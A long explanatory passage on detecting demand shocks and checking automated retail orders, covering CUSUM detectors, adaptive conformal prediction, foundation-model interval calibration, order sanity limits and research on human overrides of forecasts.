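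A retailer could add a rule that sales may not exceed the stock available. With 129 units to sell, a record of 200 sales must be wrong, however strong demand was, unless the shop received a delivery that nobody recorded. The same rule would accept the 71, because a shop with 129 units could have sold that many. Schelter and colleagues give the example of a product's colour, where "blue" is a valid entry even if the product is red. To find such errors, the shop needs a second source, such as a physical stock count. The stock figure in the computer may not help, because many systems calculate it by subtracting recorded sales.

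Deequ can also compare new data with past data. In one example, it issues a warning if the number of new records is more than three standard deviations from its previous mean, and an error if it is more than four. This would catch a missing or duplicated file, but it could also reject accurate data during a shock. Suppose a chain normally receives 50,000 sales records a day, with a standard deviation of 2,000. If a lockdown cuts this to 35,000, the check reports an error even though every record may be right. If the error stops the data from loading, the forecasting model goes on using figures from before the lockdown. According to *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*, the software can derive its thresholds from past data, but thresholds based on quiet months would have the same weakness.

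It is safer to reject only data that break a logical rule, such as repeated receipts or negative stock. The system should keep unusual but possible figures until a person has reviewed them.

### The cumulative-sum detector

Once the data have passed these checks, the shop can test whether demand has changed. A week with demand of 140 or more occurs by chance about once in 44 weeks, so a single one is weak evidence. Several in a row are much stronger evidence, and the cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, adds them up. With an allowance of 10 and a threshold of 100, the algorithm for detecting a rise in demand for the example item is:

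1. Start with a total of 0.
2. Each week, add that week's demand and subtract 110, which is normal demand plus the allowance.
3. If the result is negative, reset the total to 0.
4. If the total exceeds 100, raise an alarm.

With steady demand of 140, the total is 30, 60, 90 and then 120, so the alarm comes in week 4. Demand of 500 takes the total to 390 in week 1. To detect a fall, the shop keeps a separate total, adding 90 and subtracting demand each week. If a lockdown cuts demand to 20, that total reaches 140 in week 2.

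The allowance keeps ordinary variation from building up in the total. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, advises setting it to half the shift the user wants to detect quickly, so 10 units suits a lasting rise of 20. To estimate the new average after an alarm, the shop can use the chapter's method of dividing the total by the number of weeks it has been above zero, then adding normal demand and the allowance. Here that gives 120 / 4 + 100 + 10 = 140. The estimate is less exact with noisy data. In the chapter's example, it is 55.2 when the true average has risen from 50 to about 56.6, partly because the total was already above zero six observations before the change.

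The false-alarm rate depends on the allowance and threshold measured in standard deviations, which are 0.5 and 5 for this item. A table from SAS, a statistical software company, gives an average of 931 periods between false alarms for a detector that looks only for rises, and 465 for one that also looks for falls. With weekly data, these are about 18 and 9 years.

The next table gives the average number of weeks to an alarm for the two-sided detector and for a simpler rule, which raises an alarm when a single week is more than three standard deviations from normal (below 40 or above 160). The figures come from the textbook chapter.

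| Average demand after the change | Cumulative sum | Single-week limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (no change) | 465 | 370 |
| 110 | 38 | 155 |
| 120 | 10.4 | 43.9 |
| 140 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 160 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The cumulative sum detects small changes much sooner, while the single-week limit detects large ones slightly sooner. Many users run both and accept a few more false alarms.

These figures assume that demand is normally distributed and independent from week to week, with a known average. Seasonal demand breaks the last assumption. *Quickest detection in practice in presence of seasonality* (2020) applied a detector to call-centre data, using the same average for all half hours of the week. The threshold should have produced about one false alarm a year, but the detector's total was above it about 80% of the time, because almost every weekday was at least 20% busier than the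 overall average.

A retailer can allow for seasonality by monitoring the difference between demand and the forecast, but a forecast that adapts to recent demand can hide a shift. Suppose the forecast is a four-week average and weekly demand rises from 100 to 140 and stays there. The differences are 40, 30, 20, 10 and then 0. With the allowance subtracted each week, the running total peaks at 60, too low to trigger the alarm. The detector should instead use a seasonal forecast fixed before the monitored weeks begin.

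Retail sales are also often skewed, with many low values and a few very high ones. For such data, *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) found quite long intervals between false alarms under a standard detector, which suggests that it was slower to detect real changes than its settings implied. The remedy is to set the threshold by bootstrap. For the example item, a program would build thousands of artificial quiet histories by drawing weeks at random from real quiet ones, then choose the threshold that makes false alarms as rare as the shop wants. If one week's demand affects the next, the program first has to model that dependence and monitor only what the model leaves unexplained.

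Even a well-set detector fails if it tracks sales instead of demand. In the tenfold viral surge described earlier, the shop recorded sales of 129, 100, 100 and 129. The detector's total would be 19, 9, 0 and 19, far below 100. In the surge to a lasting 500 units a week, where the shop based its orders on recorded sales, the total would reach 100 only in week 7 and still not exceed it. The detector therefore needs an estimate of true demand, for example from page views, or the shop needs a separate alarm for repeated stockouts. One stockout is not enough to trigger that alarm, because about one normal week in five ends with a shortage.

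### Unfamiliar inputs and conflicting forecasts

A demand alarm can go off only after demand has changed. Checks on the model's inputs and forecasts run before the shop orders, and can react to a sudden rise in page views that has not yet led to sales.

One such check measures how far the inputs are from the training data. For a single input, the distance can be the number of standard deviations from its average. With several inputs, the check should also take account of how they normally move together. If x and y are the distances of sales and page views from their averages, in standard deviations, and r is their correlation, the Mahalanobis distance is

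√((x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)).

Suppose sales and page views have a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, the distance is 1.5. If sales are 1.5 above and page views 1.5 below, the distance is 6.7, so the check would flag the break in their usual relationship even though neither figure is unusual alone.

A forecast can still be good when the distance is large, as the traffic tests showed for models that standardise their input. However, Bishi and colleagues cite one comparison across datasets in which distance and error had a correlation above 0.60. A forecast can also be wrong when the distance is small, because the inputs still look normal when customers start buying for a reason that no input measures, or when empty shelves keep recorded sales near 100.

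Another check is to compare the forecasts of an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same task. In the earlier example, the two neural networks' forecasts differ by 10 units after a week of 140 units and by 440 after a week of 1,000. The larger gap is a clear sign that the training data don't determine the forecast after such a week. An alarm could go off when the gap exceeds its usual range in quiet weeks.

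Models can agree and all be wrong. Ten decision trees trained on the same history would all have the same maximum forecast of about 104, so an ensemble should include different kinds of model. After a true demand record of 400, the five simplified models compared earlier forecast anything from 104 to 580. But using different kinds of model does not help when they all receive the same misleading sales figure. If stock limits the recorded sales to 129, the forecasts range only from about 100 to 146, all far below the 212.5 that demand would reach in the forecast week of the tenfold viral surge. Bishi and colleagues also cite research showing that uncertainty estimates can become unreliable when the data shift.

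A simpler check compares the model's forecast with a basic one, such as the average of the last four weeks. It would immediately flag the linear model that forecast 2,000 units from a jump in page views when the recent average was 100. But it would miss a shock that neither forecast reflects, and it can raise a false alarm when the model is right. A model that had correctly forecast the slump in German toilet tissue sales to 36 would have looked badly wrong beside the four-week average of 190. Because a gap between the two forecasts shows only that at least one is wrong, the shop should also track which has been closer in recent weeks.

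### Conformal prediction and why a shock breaks it

Many forecasting models give a prediction interval, a range meant to contain actual demand with a stated probability. If that probability is 90%, demand should fall outside the interval about one week in ten. If these misses are independent, the chance of a miss in all of any three particular consecutive weeks is 1 in 1,000. A run of misses can therefore serve as an alarm, provided the intervals were accurate in normal times.

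Conformal prediction can make prediction intervals accurate for any forecasting model, without assuming that errors are normally distributed. The shop sets aside some past weeks that the model did not use in training and records the absolute forecast error in each. For a 90% interval based on 99 such weeks, it takes the 90th smallest error and adds it to and subtracts it from the new forecast. If an item's errors have a standard deviation of 20, this is about 33 units, so a forecast of 100 gives an interval of 67 to 133.

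The 90% follows from how the errors rank. Suppose the 99 past weeks and the new week are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. Then the new week's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is among the 90 smallest with probability 90/100, and demand then falls inside the interval.

The same method can correct a model that already produces ranges. If the model gives a range of 70 to 140 and demand is 150, the recorded error is 10. If demand is 120, which is 20 units inside the nearer limit, the error is −20. The program then widens or narrows new ranges by the appropriate quantile of these errors.

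The guarantee holds on average over all weeks. If one week in ten has a promotion, the intervals could miss demand in every promotion week, contain it in all the others, and still be right 90% of the time.

A shock breaks exchangeability, because the weeks after it come from a different distribution. If average demand jumps to 160 and the forecast stays at 100, the interval of 67 to 133 contains demand only about 9% of the time. The method does not reveal this in advance, because the 99 old errors have not changed.

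### Intervals that adapt after misses

Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed a remedy in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Instead of always asking for a 10% miss rate, their method adjusts the rate it asks for after each observation:

new working rate = old working rate + step size × (target miss rate − miss),

where the miss is 1 if demand fell outside the interval and 0 if not. A miss lowers the working rate, which widens the next interval. A week without a miss raises the rate slightly.

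The table uses a target miss rate of 0.10 and a step size of 0.05. Demand for the example item jumps to 500 while the forecast stays at 100. The recorded errors all come from quiet weeks and follow a normal distribution.

| Week of the surge | Working rate | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 67 to 133 | Miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | 62 to 138 | Miss |
| 3 | 0.010 | 48 to 152 | Miss |
| 4 | −0.035 | Infinite | Contains demand |

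When the working rate falls below zero, the interval has to contain every possible value. It then stays infinite for seven weeks, because each week without a miss raises the rate by only 0.005. The infinite interval is a clear alarm, but it doesn't help the shop decide how much to order. A programmer should also make sure the ordering policy never receives an infinite upper limit as a demand forecast.

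If the shop adds each new error to its list, the method recovers sooner. By week 3, the list contains two errors of 400, and a working rate of 0.010 produces an interval that includes demand of 500. Demand then falls outside the interval only twice, and the interval is finite, although it runs from zero to 500.

The step size controls how quickly the method reacts. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments. At that setting, the interval would become infinite after 23 straight misses, which is about a month of trading days for a share price but more than five months of weekly sales. With 0.05, a single chance miss lowers the rate to 0.055, and restoring it takes nine weeks without a miss, so the intervals change width often even in quiet periods.

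Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share-price volatility. For Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, ordinary conformal intervals often missed the actual volatility during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ones stayed close to the 90% target. They report good results for all 12 stocks they examined. But they measured the success rate over 500 trading days at a time, so ten straight misses at the start of a crisis would lower it by only two percentage points.

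### What the long-run guarantee promises

The adaptive method has a guarantee that holds however demand behaves, even without exchangeability. After T weeks, the difference between the actual miss rate and the target is at most

(the larger of the starting rate and 1 minus the starting rate, plus the step size) / (T × step size).

For the example item, this is (0.90 + 0.05) / (0.05 × T) = 19 / T. The bound holds because too many misses make the interval infinite, and an infinite interval cannot miss. The working rate can therefore never drift far below zero, which limits how many misses can build up.

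For the first 21 weeks, the guarantee rules out no miss rate, because the miss rate can't exceed the target by more than 0.90 and the guarantee's limit is still slightly larger than that (19 / 21 at week 21). After a year, the limit is 0.37, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 47%. The shop has to wait 190 weeks before the guarantee narrows the range to 0 to 20%. With the smaller step size of 0.005, the guarantee rules out no miss rate for almost four years of weekly data.

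*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because it applies only on average over the whole stream of data. The misses can all come when accuracy matters most. With a step size of 0.005, a shop could have five misses in the first five weeks of a lockdown and none in the other 47 weeks of the year, for a miss rate of just under 10%. The guarantee also doesn't require the intervals to be useful. A method that gave an infinite interval nine weeks in ten, and one too narrow to contain the outcome in the tenth, would miss 10% of the time.

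Delivery times add a further delay. The shop needs an interval for the third week ahead, when its order will arrive. It issued the intervals for the first three weeks of the surge before seeing any of the extra demand, so the interval for week 4 is the first that can widen.

Censored demand can even narrow the method's interval. In the tenfold surge, the shop met only 22% of demand, but its sales of 129, 100, 100 and 129 all lie between 67 and 133, so the software records four weeks without a miss. The working rate rises from 0.10 to 0.12 and the interval becomes slightly narrower. Weeks that end with an empty shelf should therefore not count as successes.

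### Are foundation models' intervals accurate?

A model's 80% intervals are well calibrated if actual values fall outside them 20% of the time. Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026) tested this for six foundation models in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, using data on vehicles at a Romanian road junction, Polish electricity use and an American share fund.

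On the traffic data, TimesFM and Moirai were almost perfectly calibrated when forecasting the next ten seconds. Over the next 30 minutes (1,800 steps), TimesFM's intervals missed about 93% of actual values and Moirai's missed about 76%. Chronos-2 and TiRex (a model with a recurrent memory) stayed within six percentage points of the correct rate at every range. TimesFM was among the most accurate models at ten seconds, so accurate short-range forecasts do not guarantee reliable intervals at longer ranges.

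The amount of history also mattered for Chronos-2. On the electricity data, its miss rate was 17 percentage points from the correct one with 120 hours of history and 4 points with 624 hours. A retailer could see a similar problem with a new product, which has little sales history. Sundial, which generates many possible futures, gave intervals that were much too narrow on both the electricity and share data, however much history it had.

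The worst traffic results, at the longest range, come from only two test windows because the recording lasts about two hours. Those forecasts also have many more steps than most retailers need, since 21 daily steps would cover the example item's three weeks. The short-range results are more relevant and mostly reassuring for ordinary conditions. But Michael and colleagues used no retail data and left changes in the data over time to future work, so their results do not show whether any of these intervals would hold in a lockdown.

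A retailer can repeat the test on its own products. Over 50 quiet weeks, an 80% interval should contain demand about 40 times. If the count is below 35, chance is an unlikely explanation. The first four weeks of a shock would provide little evidence about one product, but the retailer could count the misses across all its products in a single week.

### Models that output a regime probability

Other models directly estimate the probability that demand has entered a different regime. Suppose a model allows only two regimes, with average weekly demand of 100 and 160 and a standard deviation of 20 in both, and assumes a 1% chance of a switch each week. Demand of 150 is about 20 times as likely in the higher regime, so the probability that demand has switched to it is about 17% after one such week and about 80% after a second. A buyer may find these probabilities easier to use than an alarm that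 is simply on or off.

*DeRegiME*, by Wood, Zohren and Roberts (2026), builds regime probabilities into a neural forecasting model. Its regimes represent different levels of forecast uncertainty rather than different levels of demand. One might represent calm periods and another turbulent ones, and the model estimates their probabilities separately for each future week. Suppose the example item's demand has a standard deviation of 20 in the calm regime and 80 in the turbulent one. If the probability of turbulence rises from 5% to 60%, the overall standard deviation rises from about 26 to 63, while the forecast stays at 100. A policy that sets safety stock from the standard deviation would then hold more stock.

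Across ten benchmarks, *DeRegiME* improved a score for the whole predicted distribution by 20.3% compared with the strongest alternative that used the same underlying network. Its squared error improved by only 4.7%, so most of the benefit was in describing the uncertainty, which a shop needs to know to set its safety stock.

However, the model learns its regimes from past data and assumes they will recur. Their probabilities always add up to 100%, with no category for a situation unlike any in training. After a single week with demand of 500, the simple two-regime model would give a probability of nearly 100% that average demand is now 160, because 160 is closer to 500 than the other regime's average of 100. A high regime probability means only that one known regime fits better than the others, so the shop still needs a separate check of whether it fits well.

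### One alarm or thousands

For a retailer with many products, a sudden jump in the number of alarms points to a common cause, even if each alarm alone is weak evidence. With 10,000 products like the example item, detectors that respond only to rises would produce about 11 false alarms a week. If these were independent, more than 25 in one week would be very rare, while a lockdown might set off thousands. Weather, paydays and holidays affect many products at once, so the retailer should base the limit for the weekly count on past counts instead of assuming independence.

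Pooling can also reveal a change too small to see in any one product. If a lockdown cuts demand for everything by 10%, the detector for a single item takes about 38 weeks on average to detect the fall. With 10,000 independent products, average demand per product would have a standard deviation of only 0.2 units, and a fall of 10 units would be obvious within a week. But if the correlation between any two products is 0.1, averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise only as much as averaging about ten independent products, by the formula in the section on scoring. The standard deviation of the average is then about 6.3 units, and a fall of 10 could take several weeks to confirm.

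Total sales are a poor pooled measure, because a lockdown can raise demand for toilet tissue while lowering demand for sandwiches. Counting alarms for rises and falls separately, by region, category and supplier, is better. Grouping products by how people use them may also help. In Iceland, for example, the same recipe used cucumbers and sesame oil, which were probably in different categories.

A viral surge has the opposite pattern. If demand for one item jumps from 100 to 1,000 units, total demand across 10,000 such products rises by less than 0.1%, and the item's alarm is one of about a dozen that week. The retailer can find it by ranking alarms by size, because a false alarm usually exceeds the threshold of 100 only slightly, while demand of 1,000 takes the item's running total to 890 in a single week.

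The retailer can also raise the threshold so that somebody has fewer alarms to check. According to the SAS table, a threshold of 120 instead of 100 would cut false alarms from about 11 to 4 a week. The average time to detect a rise to 140 would increase only from 4.0 to 4.7 weeks. For a product with skewed sales, the retailer would have to set the threshold by bootstrap, a method that *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data* (2020) applies to a whole panel of series.

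Comparing products and shops can also distinguish a shock from a data fault that passed the earlier checks. If every product in one shop sells exactly twice as much as usual while nearby shops report a normal week, the likely cause is a duplicated file. If only one supplier's products fall to a twelfth of normal, someone has probably confused cases with units. A lockdown affects many shops at once and changes demand for different products by different amounts.

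## Checking orders before they are sent

An order can be wrong even when the sales data are sound and the forecast looks normal, for example if the software fails to count 100 units due next week. Checks on the order itself can catch such errors whatever their cause. They run after the ordering policy sets a quantity and before the order goes to the supplier.

### Hard limits

The simplest checks enforce limits that don't depend on expected demand. An order can't be negative, must be a whole number of packs and must meet the supplier's minimum. If the example item comes in cases of 12, the shop can order 96 or 108 units but not 100. The check should also confirm the unit of measure, because a supplier that reads "100" as cases will deliver 1,200 units. Xie and colleagues allowed fractional quantities when training their ordering policy, so a system like theirs needs a rounding step.

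Order limits based on shelf life and storage depend partly on expected sales. Suppose the item keeps for four weeks after delivery and the shop sells the oldest units first. This Monday's order arrives in two weeks, so it must be sold within six weeks, along with all the stock ahead of it. The shop sells 100 units a week, or 600 in that time, so with an inventory position of 229 it can order at most 371. A storeroom that holds 450 units gives a limit of 421, because the shop expects to have 29 units left when the order arrives. A budget covers all of the week's orders, so the software needs a rule for which ones to reduce when their total cost exceeds it.

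In one simulated test, Xie and colleagues capped orders at 500 units when a typical order was about 200. A cap prevents absurd quantities, but it can hide a fault. If the software silently cuts an order from 10,000 units to 500, the shop still receives goods it doesn't need, and nobody investigates. A live system should record the original quantity and raise an alarm.

### Cover, recent orders and the fallback policy

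Weeks of cover is the inventory position after the order, divided by weekly demand. On a typical Monday this is (229 + 100) / 100, or 3.3 weeks. Under the four-week-average policy, cover has a standard deviation of about 0.3 in quiet times, so limits of 2.4 and 4.2 weeks would flag about one normal order in 370.

The check should not use the policy's own forecast. In the earlier example, a typing error raised the forecast to 1,075 and the order to 3,025 units. That is three weeks of cover at the forecast rate but more than 32 weeks at the normal rate.

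A wrong stock figure can also make cover look normal. If the stock file is missing and the software assumes a position of zero, it orders 329 units, which appears to be 3.3 weeks of cover. A ceiling of three times the normal order catches this. The normal order should be the median of recent orders. After one order for 800 and three for 100, the mean is 275, which would raise the ceiling to 825 and let a second order for 800 pass. The shop should also compare each order with those of some months ago, because orders that grow by 20% a week are six times as large after ten weeks without a sudden jump in any week.

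The next check compares the order with one from a fallback policy, here the fixed level of 329. For an item with steady demand, this adds little to the cover check. It is more useful when conditions change, as long as the fallback accounts for the change. If the lead time doubles, the right order at a position of 229 is 309 units, which exceeds both the cover limit and the ceiling. A fallback that includes the lead time also orders 309, which is a good reason to release the order. The comparison will not catch an error in the stock file if both policies use that file.

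Some unusual orders are legitimate. A shop may stock up before a promotion, a factory closure or an announced price rise, and it should order none of a product it is discontinuing. Staff should enter these exceptions in advance with a reason, a maximum quantity and an end date, so that an exception doesn't also let later mistakes through.

### Totals by supplier and category

Suppose a new version of the forecasting model overestimates demand by 5% for every product from one supplier. The example item's level rises by 15 units, so the shop orders 115 instead of 100 that week. Orders under the four-week-average policy have a standard deviation of 38, so no check on a single item would catch the extra 15 units. Orders then return to about 100 a week, but the shop continues to hold 15 units too many.

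If the supplier provides 1,000 similar items with independent demand, their orders normally total 100,000 units with a standard deviation of about 1,200, so an excess of 15,000 is obvious. If every pair of items has a correlation of 0.1, however, the standard deviation is about 12,100, and the excess could just reflect a busy week. Subtracting the week's total sales from total orders reduces the standard deviation to about 6,700, which makes the excess noticeable but not conclusive. The retailer should also monitor the total inventory position, because it stays 15,000 units too high after weekly orders return to normal.

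The same totals, kept separately for each supplier and category as with demand alarms, can reveal orders that are all slightly too small.

### Consistency tests

Other inputs have rules like the earlier one that more stock should never raise an order. Such rules expose faults that appear only when the tester compares a policy's orders in related cases, and the tester doesn't need to know the correct order. For example, an order for 110 units at a stock position of 239 looks ordinary, but it is suspect if the same policy orders 100 at 229.

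| Change to one input | Expected effect on the order | Legitimate exception |
|---|---|---|
| More stock | Falls or stays the same, by no more than the extra stock | Pack sizes and delivery charges can cause a larger fall |
| Same stock of perishable goods, but fresher | Falls or stays the same | Customers refuse the older units |
| Higher recent demand | Rises or stays the same | Customers have stocked up and will soon buy less |
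| Higher purchase cost | Falls or stays the same | The supplier has announced a further rise |
| Higher selling price | Rises or stays the same | The model also uses price to predict demand |
| Longer lead time | Rises or stays the same | The goods would arrive after the season ends |

*Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* collects proofs of the rules on stock and freshness, and derives the rules on cost and price for a simple model with lost sales. The proofs make assumptions that a shop may not meet. For example, if the shop rounds orders up to full cases of 12, it orders 108 units at a position of 232 and 96 at 233, so one extra unit of stock reduces the order by 12. The tester should test the order before it is rounded or change the stock by several cases at a time.

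The squared penalty that the paper uses in training, averaged over many cases, can also serve as a score. Sampling those cases evenly from a wide range of stock levels, as some earlier work on neural networks did, prepares for a shock better than using only the levels that occur in practice. The paper rejects the alternative of building a network whose orders cannot rise with stock, because such networks are less flexible or hard to train and because this constraint would not limit how strongly the order responds to stock.

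Theory also provides a ceiling for shops whose customers leave when the shelf is empty. The paper cites a 1969 proof that, with steady demand, the best order never exceeds any of several limits. For the example item these are:

- 329 minus the inventory position
- 224 minus the units due next week, where 224 is the 0.8 quantile of two weeks' demand
- 117, the 0.8 quantile of one week's demand.

On a typical Monday the limits are 100, 124 and 117, so the order should be at most 100. If the shelf is empty and no deliveries are due, the order-up-to rule gives an order of 329, but the lowest limit in that case is 117. The goods take two weeks to arrive, and customers who come before then will have gone elsewhere.

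### Trying the checks on corrupted orders

Before using a check, the retailer should find out which errors it catches. A tester can take a large set of past orders that staff consider correct, introduce known faults into some of them, and run every check on the whole set. The tester then measures the share of faults caught, the share of good orders flagged, and the cost of the faults that got through. With 1,000 corrupted orders, a measured catch rate of 90% is accurate to within about two percentage points.

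The table uses the cover limits of 2.4 and 4.2 weeks and a ceiling of 300 units. Most rows start from the normal order of 100 at a position of 229.

| Fault | Order | First check to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign | −100 | Hard limit |
| Extra zero | 1,000 | Cover (12.3 weeks) |
| Lost order line | 0 | Cover (2.3 weeks) |
| Goods due next week left out | 200 | Cover (4.3 weeks), if the check has its own list of outstanding orders |
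| Stock file missing | 329 | Ceiling on recent orders |
| Forecasts 5% too high for one supplier | 115 | Supplier total, if demand is not strongly correlated |
| Order rises with stock | 110 at a position of 239 | Consistency test |
| Sales record misses most of a surge | 151 | None |

The good orders in the test should include unusual ones, such as orders for promotions and the correct orders from shock scenarios. Otherwise the tester will choose limits that work in quiet weeks but block the right order in a crisis. A check can also score well on faults the tester invented and miss a real one, so the list of faults should include every past ordering error the company knows about. Whoever sets the limits should not see all the faults beforehand.

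### Orders that are too small

The orders for 800 and 151 units both followed a week when demand jumped to 500. In one shop customers waited for stock. In the other they left, and the shop recorded only its sales.

| Check | Order for 800 | Order for 151 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory position before the order | −171 | 200 |
| Cover at normal demand (limits 2.4 and 4.2 weeks) | 6.3, flagged | 3.5, passed |
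| Three times the normal order (limit 300) | Flagged | Passed |
| Difference from the fixed level (limit 90 either way) | +300, flagged | +22, passed |

If the surge is over, the flags on the order for 800 are right, because the shop needs only 500 units. But the ceiling of 300 would also block the correct order for 500. The cover check would pass the order for 500 because it accounts for waiting customers.

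The order for 151 may be a more expensive error than the order for 800. If demand stays at 500, the shop loses 349 sales in the week the order arrives, at a cost of 1,396. The next three orders, for 100, 100 and 189 units, also stay below the ceiling, and the shop loses another 1,111 sales, which brings the four-week cost to 5,840. If demand has returned to normal, the surplus from the order for 800 costs 1,500, even under the slow four-week-average policy.

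Order checks need lower limits as well as upper ones. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, gives examples of pricing software failing in both directions. One unsupervised algorithm priced a textbook at $23 million, while another mistake priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost some small sellers up to £100,000.

A fixed lower limit would not stop the order for 151, which is larger than normal. The check needs evidence of demand beyond the weekly sales figure. At 500 units a week, the 129 units on the shelf sell out in less than two days. Each weekly order has to cover about a week's demand, and 151 units is 30% of that. A suitable rule would flag any item that sells out within four days and has an order below half a week's demand, based on the rate of sales before it ran out. The rule would almost never apply in a normal week, because demand would have to be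 more than twice its usual level to sell 129 units in four days.

If the surge lasts, the right order for this shop is about 517 units. The order-up-to rule gives 1,329, but about 800 of those units are for customers who will have left before the delivery, so a reviewer who raises the order should not simply accept the larger figure.

### Whether to hold or release an order

The decision about a flagged order concerns only the units in dispute. In the shop where customers wait, 500 of the 800 units are needed even if the surge is over. Suppose each further unit earns 4 if the surge lasts, by preventing a shortage, and loses 1 if it ends. If p is the chance that the surge lasts, an extra unit is worth ordering when

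4 × p > 1 × (1 − p), or p > 0.2.

If the surge has a 30% chance of lasting, each extra unit ordered gains 0.5 on average, but at 10% it loses 0.5. The break-even chance is low because a shortage costs four times as much as a leftover. A manager who holds every large order until the surge is certain to last will usually wait too long.

The loss of 1 is the cost of one unit left over for one week, but a large surplus takes several weeks to sell. If the surge ends and the shop orders nothing until the surplus is sold, the first 100 extra units stay in stock for one week, the next 100 for two weeks, and so on.

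| Extra units beyond 500 | Weeks in stock if the surge ends | Chance of lasting needed |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 1 | 20% |
| Second 100 | 2 | 33% |
| Third 100 | 3 | 43% |
| Fourth 100 | 4 | 50% |

An order for 800 is therefore right if the chance that the surge lasts is between 43% and 50%. A reviewer who thinks the chance is about 25% should send an order for 600. The required chance is higher for goods that spoil or go out of fashion. With a loss of 6 per unsold unit, for example, even the first extra unit is worth ordering only if the chance is at least 60%.

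Holding the whole order can cost more than sending it. Suppose the surge is over, but a reviewer delays the order for 800 units until the next Monday. No goods arrive in week 4, so the shop ends the week 471 units short, at a cost of 1,884. Sending the order at once would have left a surplus costing only 600. It is better to send the undisputed 500 units immediately and decide on the other 300 once another week's demand is known. If the surge lasts, delaying those 300 costs up to 1,200.

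Waiting costs less when a shop can also buy from a faster supplier. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* studies shops that can buy from a cheap, slow supplier and an expensive, fast one. If the fast supplier delivers in one week instead of two and charges 1 more per unit, the shop can wait to decide on the 300 units and still have them in week 4. Waiting costs an extra 300 if the surge lasts and nothing if it ends.

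The shop can also order the disputed units at once with the right to cancel. If cancelling costs 0.5 per unit and the shop will know within a week whether the surge has ended, ordering is worthwhile when the chance that the surge will last exceeds 0.5 / 4.5, or 11%. But if many shops place orders they expect to cancel, the supplier may mistake them for real demand and produce too much. If the supplier accepts returns instead, the best policy in the paper's simple model is to order when stock is below one level, return goods when it is above a second, higher level, and do nothing in between.

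If a review ends before the supplier's weekly deadline, its only drawback is the staff time it takes. The retailer should decide in advance what order the software will send if nobody responds by then.

### The number of orders people can review

Suppose a retailer places 1,000,000 order lines, each for one product at one location, and 20 of them are wrong. A check that catches 90% of the wrong lines and flags 0.1% of the good ones would produce 18 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 1.8% of its alarms would be real.

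Reviewing these orders takes about 85 hours at five minutes each. In Xie and colleagues' data from Alibaba, the interval between orders is typically four or seven days, so a million lines could be a week's orders or less for a retailer of that size. Reviewing would then take at least two full-time employees. They would find it hard to stay attentive because 98% of the orders they check should be approved. The retailer can measure their attention by adding a few corrupted orders to the queue and counting how many they find, provided the software removes these test orders before anything goes to a supplier.

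Looser limits reduce reviewers' work but miss more errors. If the check flagged only 0.02% of good lines and caught 80% of the wrong ones, reviewers would have about 216 flagged lines to check, 16 of them wrong. This would take 18 hours instead of 85, but two more errors would get through. Whether the time saved is worth it depends on how serious those two errors are.

Reviewers should therefore begin with the flagged orders that put the most money at risk. Ranking by size would put the order for 800 above the order for 151, although the smaller order could lose more money. If the surge lasts, the order for 151 would lead to 349 lost sales, costing 1,396. If the surge ends and the shop then stops ordering, the order for 800 would leave 300 surplus units, costing about 600. Where the retailer can estimate how likely each error is, it should multiply the loss by that probability.

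Suppose only 100 of the 1,018 alarms put more than 1,000 at risk, and these include 12 of the 18 real errors. A reviewer can check the 100 alarms in about eight hours, and the other six errors cost less than 6,000 in total. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the low-ranked alarms, since the ranking depends on stock and demand figures that may be wrong.

These calculations assume a quiet week. In a lockdown, many correct orders would break limits based on ordinary trading. If the share of correct order lines flagged rose from 0.1% to 5%, there would be about 50,000 false alarms. Reviewers could not examine them individually, but they could group them by supplier, category and suspected cause, check a sample from each, and make one decision for each group. The tester should include a lockdown week in the offline trial, with the number of reviewers who would be available.

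### Do people improve the orders they change?

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. Overall, the overrides significantly reduced the profitability of the tool's decisions, but merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. A growing product resembles one in a lasting surge, because in both cases past sales understate future demand and people may know something that the data do not yet show. But growth over a product's life is usually slower than a surge, so the merchants may have had more time to understand it.

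Store managers can also know about costs that the software leaves out. Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2007), in *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment*, examined 19,417 combinations of item and store at five supermarkets. Managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quiet ones. The researchers concluded that this improved on the automated system, which did not account for the cost of handling goods in the store or the extra sales from better availability. A procedure that imitated the managers' changes produced a more even workload than the managers did, with similar stock. Repeated overrides of the same kind may therefore point to something missing from the ordering policy, which a retailer can add so that people don't have to make the same correction each week.

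More data exist on changes to forecasts than on changes to orders. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) draws on more than 60,000 forecasts. When planners raised a forecast, they were much less likely to improve its accuracy than when they lowered one, and more likely to move it in the wrong direction, which suggests a bias towards optimism. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) covers about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products.

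This is discouraging for surges, when the useful correction is usually upwards. Yet a change that makes forecasts less accurate can still be profitable. If raising an order is right one time in three, and each extra unit gains 4 when the increase is right and loses 1 when it is wrong, the average gain is 0.67 per extra unit. That holds only for modest increases, where the shop can sell the extra stock within a week or so if it proves unnecessary.

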